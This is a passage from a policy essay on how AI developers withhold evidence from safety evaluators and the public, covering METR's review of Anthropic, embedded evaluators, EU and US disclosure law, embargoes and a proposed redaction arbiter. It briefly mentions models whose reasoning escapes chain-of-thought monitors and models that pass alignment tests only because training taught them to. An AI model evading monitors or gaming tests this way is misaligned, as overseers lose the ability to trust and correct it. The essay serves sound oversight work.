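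The public wording, "roughly two", could not have helped a rival train a better model. It was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which a worried reader most needed to know. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

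A developer can avoid redactions by leaving the evidence out of its report. When METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR didn't judge whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

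Earlier reviews had much less trouble with redactions. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what was missing, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said that none of it affected the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the unedited chains of thought. Apart from exceptions METR noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

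The difference is probably due to what METR was assessing. In the earlier reviews it mostly studied what models could do and whether they might misbehave, which it could judge from their behaviour. In November it studied how fast a company was improving its methods, and the best evidence for that was information about the methods. If AI systems do more of the research, the most important safety questions will increasingly be of this kind, and the redactions will get heavier unless someone changes the rules.

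McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a report could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic would again choose what to include.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, justifies this on the grounds that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will see the unpublished information and publish their evidence and conclusions. The November report was a separate project that began earlier, so its redaction terms don't show how the new arrangement will work.

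According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture keeps part of how the models are built secret from even the most trusted outsiders. It could also keep them from seeing something relevant to safety, since an architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make its chain of thought less useful to a monitor.

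Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Under the terms of the November report, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, so the new terms are a clear improvement. Anthropic is planning three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, starts at that level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, with the same right to dispute redactions as METR.

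These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on access.

An arrangement like this preserves almost all the benefit of withholding. In the earlier invented example, a rival learned a secret method at a total rate of 2.4 a year, for a mean delay of five months. If evaluators leak the method at a rate of 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years on average, the total rises to 2.45 and the mean delay falls by about three days. For a method that is harder to discover, with a total rate of 0.8, the same evaluators would shorten a 15-month delay by nearly four weeks, which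 is still small.

The rate of leaks depends on how well evaluators protect what they know. In February, METR (2026) described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers on a project know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. But METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works for several leading companies is an attractive target because a thief could get secrets from all of them at once.

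METR's independence is a harder problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't check Anthropic properly because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to decline the job under the standards for accountants.

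METR is funded by donations rather than fees, and in November it published an uncomfortable conclusion about Anthropic, so it isn't simply captured. The stronger objection is that it lacks authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. METR's main protection at present is that doing so would embarrass Anthropic.

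Even a perfectly independent evaluator couldn't audit AI risk the way an accountant audits a company's books. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI, as the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before METR had to ask readers to rely on its judgement. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could find true or false, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. An evaluator's report is therefore partly an opinion, and other researchers can improve on it only if they can see the evidence behind it.

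Her argument implies that telling a few trusted people can't fully replace telling the public, because the field would be slower to work out what counts as safe if only they knew. It doesn't require developers to publish their recipes.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union requires the most disclosure. Its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. This documentation is close to a full training recipe. It must cover the architecture and number of parameters, the training process and main design choices, the data and how the developer prepared it, and the compute used. Developers must also give a shorter document on what the model can and can't do to firms that build products on it, and can protect their trade secrets when they write it. They must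 publish a summary of the training data.

If officials keep the documentation confidential, as the Act requires, rivals gain nothing from it. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which gives the developer a reason not to omit awkward details. But documentation describes what a developer believes it did. Anthropic's error, which let the reward code see the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, would not have appeared in a description written before Anthropic noticed it. To find such errors, someone has to look at the training data, as an embedded evaluator might.

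California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less disclosure about training and more about safety. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. They must report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and they can't punish certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

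Neither state requires developers to publish their training methods, so withholding them remains legal. California lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. They must describe and justify any redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban would probably not have covered Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", since the company's central estimate was below two.

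The federal government relies on developers' cooperation. Anthropic says that the companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. CAISI has tested some American models before release under agreements with their developers. The government can test what a model can do without knowing how it was trained, but these tests are much less useful for learning how the model came to behave as it does or how soon the next one will arrive.

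### Publishing later

A developer can also withhold a method for a while and then publish it. The six-month embargo that the Financial Times reported at Google DeepMind is the best-known example. The cost and the benefit both depend on how soon rivals would have learned the method anyway. If they learn it at a constant rate λ and the developer publishes after T years, the average delay that secrecy adds is

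average delay = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

| Embargo | Delay for a method with λ = 2.4 a year | Delay if half of methods are easy to guess (λ = 4.0) and half are hard (λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| never published | 5.0 months | 9.0 months |

If others rediscover all secret methods at the same constant rate, a six-month embargo gives 70% of the delay that permanent secrecy would. If some methods are easy to rediscover and others hard, it gives only 42%, because most of the benefit of permanent secrecy comes from the few methods that nobody else finds for a long time. A developer could therefore lose little by publishing most of its methods after six months or a year, as long as it withheld the rare ones that seemed hard to rediscover. Recognising those methods may be difficult.

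A longer embargo makes academics' advice on the current model less useful. Delay is much less justified for safety findings. If a company discovers that a common training technique makes models deceptive, its rivals will keep using the technique until the company tells them.

An embargo also does little to stop a company from hiding embarrassing research, such as the papers unflattering to Gemini that DeepMind was reportedly reluctant to release. If a paper comes out automatically when the embargo ends, the company can only delay bad news, but if managers review the paper again at that point, they can still block it.

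### Who could check the redactions

| Arrangement | Who sees the withheld material | What discourages unjustified redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November report | the METR staff on the project | METR can say that its conclusions depend on redacted evidence |
| Embedded METR team | six METR staff, except for the architecture | Anthropic must keep redactions narrow, and METR can dispute them in public |
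| EU documentation | the AI Office, on request | fines for withholding it |
| California's law | nobody outside, unless the state investigates | a stated reason for each redaction, and a copy of the full text |
| Embargo on papers | the company's own managers | nothing, unless publication is automatic |

None of these arrangements lets a neutral person read a redacted passage and order the developer to restore it for the public. METR can complain that a redaction is unjustified, but if Anthropic says it is necessary, readers can't tell who is right.

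Evaluators have come closest to doing this job. In 2025, when Anthropic wrote its first pilot report on sabotage by its models, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and discussed the redactions in its review. Such a review helps when the company has written the report and the evaluator can compare the versions, but not when the company redacts the evaluator's own report, as Anthropic did in November, because the evaluator is then a party to the dispute.

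When an American agency refuses to release a document under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read it in private and order the agency to release any parts that don't need protecting. An arbiter for AI safety reports could work the same way. It would need a few technically competent readers, and each would add to the risk of a leak. By the earlier calculation, the loss would be days or weeks.

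The arbiter could ask whether each passage would change what a competent rival did next, and whether it would change how worried a reader ought to be. The private wording of the August report would not have qualified for secrecy, since it would worry readers and rivals would learn almost nothing from it. The analysis of bottlenecks is a harder case, because it could both worry readers and help rivals. For such passages, the arbiter could write a summary or have the developer publish figures on a rescaled axis, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's compute. Anthropic could, for example, show how its algorithmic efficiency had grown relative to 2024 without naming the methods responsible. Rivals would learn how fast Anthropic was progressing, as they did about OpenAI when it published its log-perplexity, but they would not learn the methods they'd need to speed up their own work.

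Redactions could also expire. By the earlier figures, only 9 to 23% of methods are still secret after a year. A developer could therefore promise to publish redacted evidence after a year unless the arbiter agreed that a particular passage would still help a rival. Readers could then check whether METR's judgement in 2026 was sound and decide how far to trust its next report.

Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He thinks legislators should see the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. This would let Congress overrule the company without waiting for a new institution. But it would give the evidence to politicians, who may have their own reasons to release or suppress it, and it would probably happen only once, after an alarming headline, instead of with every report.

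Whoever appoints the arbiter could undermine it. If developers choose and pay it, Gyges's complaint about METR applies again. If the government does, the arbiter answers to an administration that has rejected a slowdown and wants American companies to win, and may be reluctant to publish evidence that they are moving too fast.
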